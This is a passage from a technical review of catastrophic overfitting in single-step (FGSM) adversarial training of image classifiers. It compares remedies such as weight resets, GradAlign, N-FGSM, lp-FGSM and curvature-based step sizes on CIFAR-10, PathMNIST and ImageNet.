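The reset is added to a method that also penalises differences between the class scores for clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5% in the runs with the reset. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

The reset barely helps plain FGSM training because the average drifts too, so the weights return to a state that is already getting worse. Accuracy under AutoAttack ended at 38.3% with the reset, compared with 37.3% without it in the same benchmark. With no limit on the number of resets, Pan's rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs.

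The timing of the reset matters even with the stronger method. In one run, using a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by one epoch. The average had deteriorated by then, and accuracy ended at 7.9%. Another run without the reset collapsed on the test images while accuracy on the validation images stayed high, so no rule based on validation accuracy would have detected the collapse.

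### Enforcing local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on one minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM loss. This encourages the gradient to keep the same direction throughout the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign raised accuracy under PGD from 0.02% to 47.6%, compared with 50.0% for PGD-10 training. At 16/255, it reached 28.9%, compared with 33.2% for PGD-10 training.

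The price is double backpropagation, which FGSM training was meant to avoid. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried adding a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient to FGSM training. Each objective penalises some shapes of loss that the other misses, so combining them is a useful test. At 8/255, the combination prevented the collapse and reached 46.7%. At 16/255, it averaged 13.6% with a standard deviation of 11 points. They think GradAlign does better because it doesn't penalise the gradient's length. This is consistent with the threshold 2‖g‖₁/(Kd), because penalising the length lowers the threshold unless the curvature also falls.

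ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, also adds a penalty to keep the loss locally linear. In *SORA*'s comparison it stayed robust on medical images where many other methods failed, but it needed much more computation or memory than the least demanding methods. Its results on CIFAR-10 are erratic. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation over runs. Pan reprints these figures from a benchmark that uses a single training procedure for all methods.

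| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 16.6% ± 0.5 | 14.9% ± 3.8 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% ± 2.2 | 16.3% ± 0.7 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 24.9% ± 0.5 | 18.8% ± 0.1 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 25.4% ± 0.1 | 17.9% ± 0.2 |
| ELLE | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 21.2% ± 2.4 | 18.8% ± 0.2 |

The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, so even plain FGSM training is scored on its state before the collapse. The standard deviation of 25 points across ELLE's CIFAR-10 runs suggests that at least one failed completely.

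### Adding noise

N-FGSM (de Jorge et al., 2022) adds stronger noise to the input than the usual random start, then takes the gradient step without clipping the total perturbation to the budget. It has no penalty for nonlinearity and doesn't need double backpropagation, but in the table it comes within a point of GradAlign on all three datasets.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that random starts help by shortening the perturbation, but that doesn't explain this result. If the sign step has size ε and the result isn't clipped, independent noise makes the perturbation longer on average than FGSM's. Shortening the step is one way to avoid catastrophic overfitting, but noise must also help in some other way. Perhaps it prevents the network from lowering the loss only at the point where FGSM would land.

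Noise also has limits. On PathMNIST at 8/255, *SORA* reports 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM.

### Changing the norm of the attack

Mehouachi and Jabari start from the observation that training collapses mainly under ℓ∞ budgets. They attribute this to concentrated gradients, in which a few coordinates carry most of the length. To measure concentration, they use

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

This quantity, a version of the participation ratio from physics, ranges from 1, when only one coordinate has nonzero slope, to d, when all slopes have the same size. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d). It is about 0.8 for a gradient with Gaussian entries, and 0.1 if only 1% of the coordinates have nonzero slopes, all of the same size. In the second case, if a sign step moves every coordinate by ε, 99% of those coordinates add nothing to first order but can still add curvature.

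The paper that introduced ℓp-FGSM reports that PR₁ dropped sharply when the network collapsed. To counter this, the method chooses a separate norm for each image. It uses the general ℓp attack that Lyu and colleagues derived in 2015 and lowers p when the gradient is concentrated, so that coordinates with small slopes move less.

In the earlier example, with gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, PR₁ is 1.98 out of a possible 3, and the FGSM step has a cosine of 0.81 with the gradient. If the trainer sets a target cosine of 0.85, the method uses p ≈ 12, which changes the perturbation from (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) to about (0.097, −0.088, 0.082).

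On ImageNet at 6/255, ℓp-FGSM reached 19.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM. In one benchmark, training with ℓp-FGSM took 1.02 times as long as with plain FGSM.

The evidence that concentration causes the collapse is weaker than the results. Mehouachi and Jabari compare ℓ∞ training at 8/255 with ℓ2 training at 32/255, but on CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 perturbation is only about a fourteenth as long, so the ℓ2 network may have avoided the collapse because it trained on much smaller changes. Lowering p at a fixed budget also shortens the perturbation. For a gradient with entries of equal size, p = 32 reduces the change to each input value from 8/255 to about 6.2/255.

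Their framework also assumes that training makes the loss convex within the budget. Every FGSM example that lowers the loss contradicts this assumption.

The concentration and nonlinearity explanations partly overlap. The threshold 2‖g‖₁/(Kd) equals 2‖g‖₂√PR₁/(Kd), so for a given gradient length and curvature, a more concentrated gradient lowers the budget at which the remainder can outweigh the linear term.

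### Setting the step size from curvature

*SORA* keeps the sign direction but asks how far to move. Let g be the gradient at the start of a step of size α, and g′ the gradient at its end. The slope of the loss along the sign direction changes from ‖g‖₁ to sign(g)·g′. If the loss is quadratic, the slope falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − r), where r = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

The loss is highest at that distance. For a linear loss, r = 1 and the method takes the largest allowed step, as it does whenever the slope isn't decreasing. For the loss 20t(1 − t), a full step changes the slope from 20 to −20, so r = −1 and α* = ½, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

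Training computes both gradients anyway, so the estimate adds almost no computation. It comes too late to use on the batch that produced it, so *SORA* applies a running average of r to the next batch. The implementation also replaces α in the numerator with a constant and draws the step for each coordinate at random between 0 and α*.

On PathMNIST, *SORA* reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Removing the curvature-based step size lowered PGD-10 accuracy there from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draws lowered it by only 0.2 points.

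On CIFAR-10, *SORA* almost always used its maximum of 2ε after the first few batches, so the curvature estimate hardly matters. Combined with a random start, this makes its perturbations about 1.3 times as long as FGSM's. *SORA* is therefore another method that avoids the collapse without shortening the perturbation.

### Cause or symptom?

A network that resists FGSM but fails under PGD with the same perturbation budget must have an input gradient that changes within that budget, because FGSM would already be the strongest attack if the gradient were constant. Low gradient alignment is therefore almost logically guaranteed in collapsed networks, and finding it does little to explain what started the collapse.

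Timing is better evidence that the loss of local linearity is a step on the way to the collapse. In one run described in *SORA*, gradient alignment, a measure of local linearity, began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan found a longer warning period with a related measure. Stronger evidence still comes from GradAlign, which acts directly on alignment. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it prevented the collapse even at 32/255, although clean accuracy there was only 23%.

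Why the gradient changes is less clear. One rival explanation is that the network learns to recognise the perturbation. FGSM computes its signs from the correct label, so the pattern it adds may reveal that label, and a network that learns to use the pattern can classify the attacked image easily. Pan mentions such analyses under the name self-fitting. The explanation is consistent with the rise in FGSM accuracy to 86.7%, about the same as the average clean accuracy of these networks. It could also explain why moving against the gradient's signs causes errors, since the reversed pattern would be misleading.

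Recognising the pattern still requires a nonlinear loss, because the loss must first rise in the FGSM direction, by the definition of the gradient, and then fall by the end of the step. Label information could explain why training creates this bump, but the bump would still be why FGSM misses the worst case.

*SORA* attributes catastrophic overfitting to perturbations of a fixed size and limited variety, which let the network lower the loss only at the points the attack reaches. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's modified PGD also moved every coordinate by exactly ε, yet training did not collapse, which is evidence that fixed size alone is not enough to cause the problem. However, modified PGD took its signs from several gradients, so it could still find high-loss points that a single step would miss.

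Once the collapse begins, it probably reinforces itself. Pan points out that when FGSM no longer raises the loss, the network is in effect training on clean images. Nothing in clean training keeps the loss linear. This would explain why the collapse is so fast and why clean accuracy rises at the same time.

None of these accounts predicts which runs will fail. Without the reset, half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs with the stronger method collapsed, though all used identical settings. Adding measurement code altered the sequence of random numbers, which was enough to change which runs collapsed.
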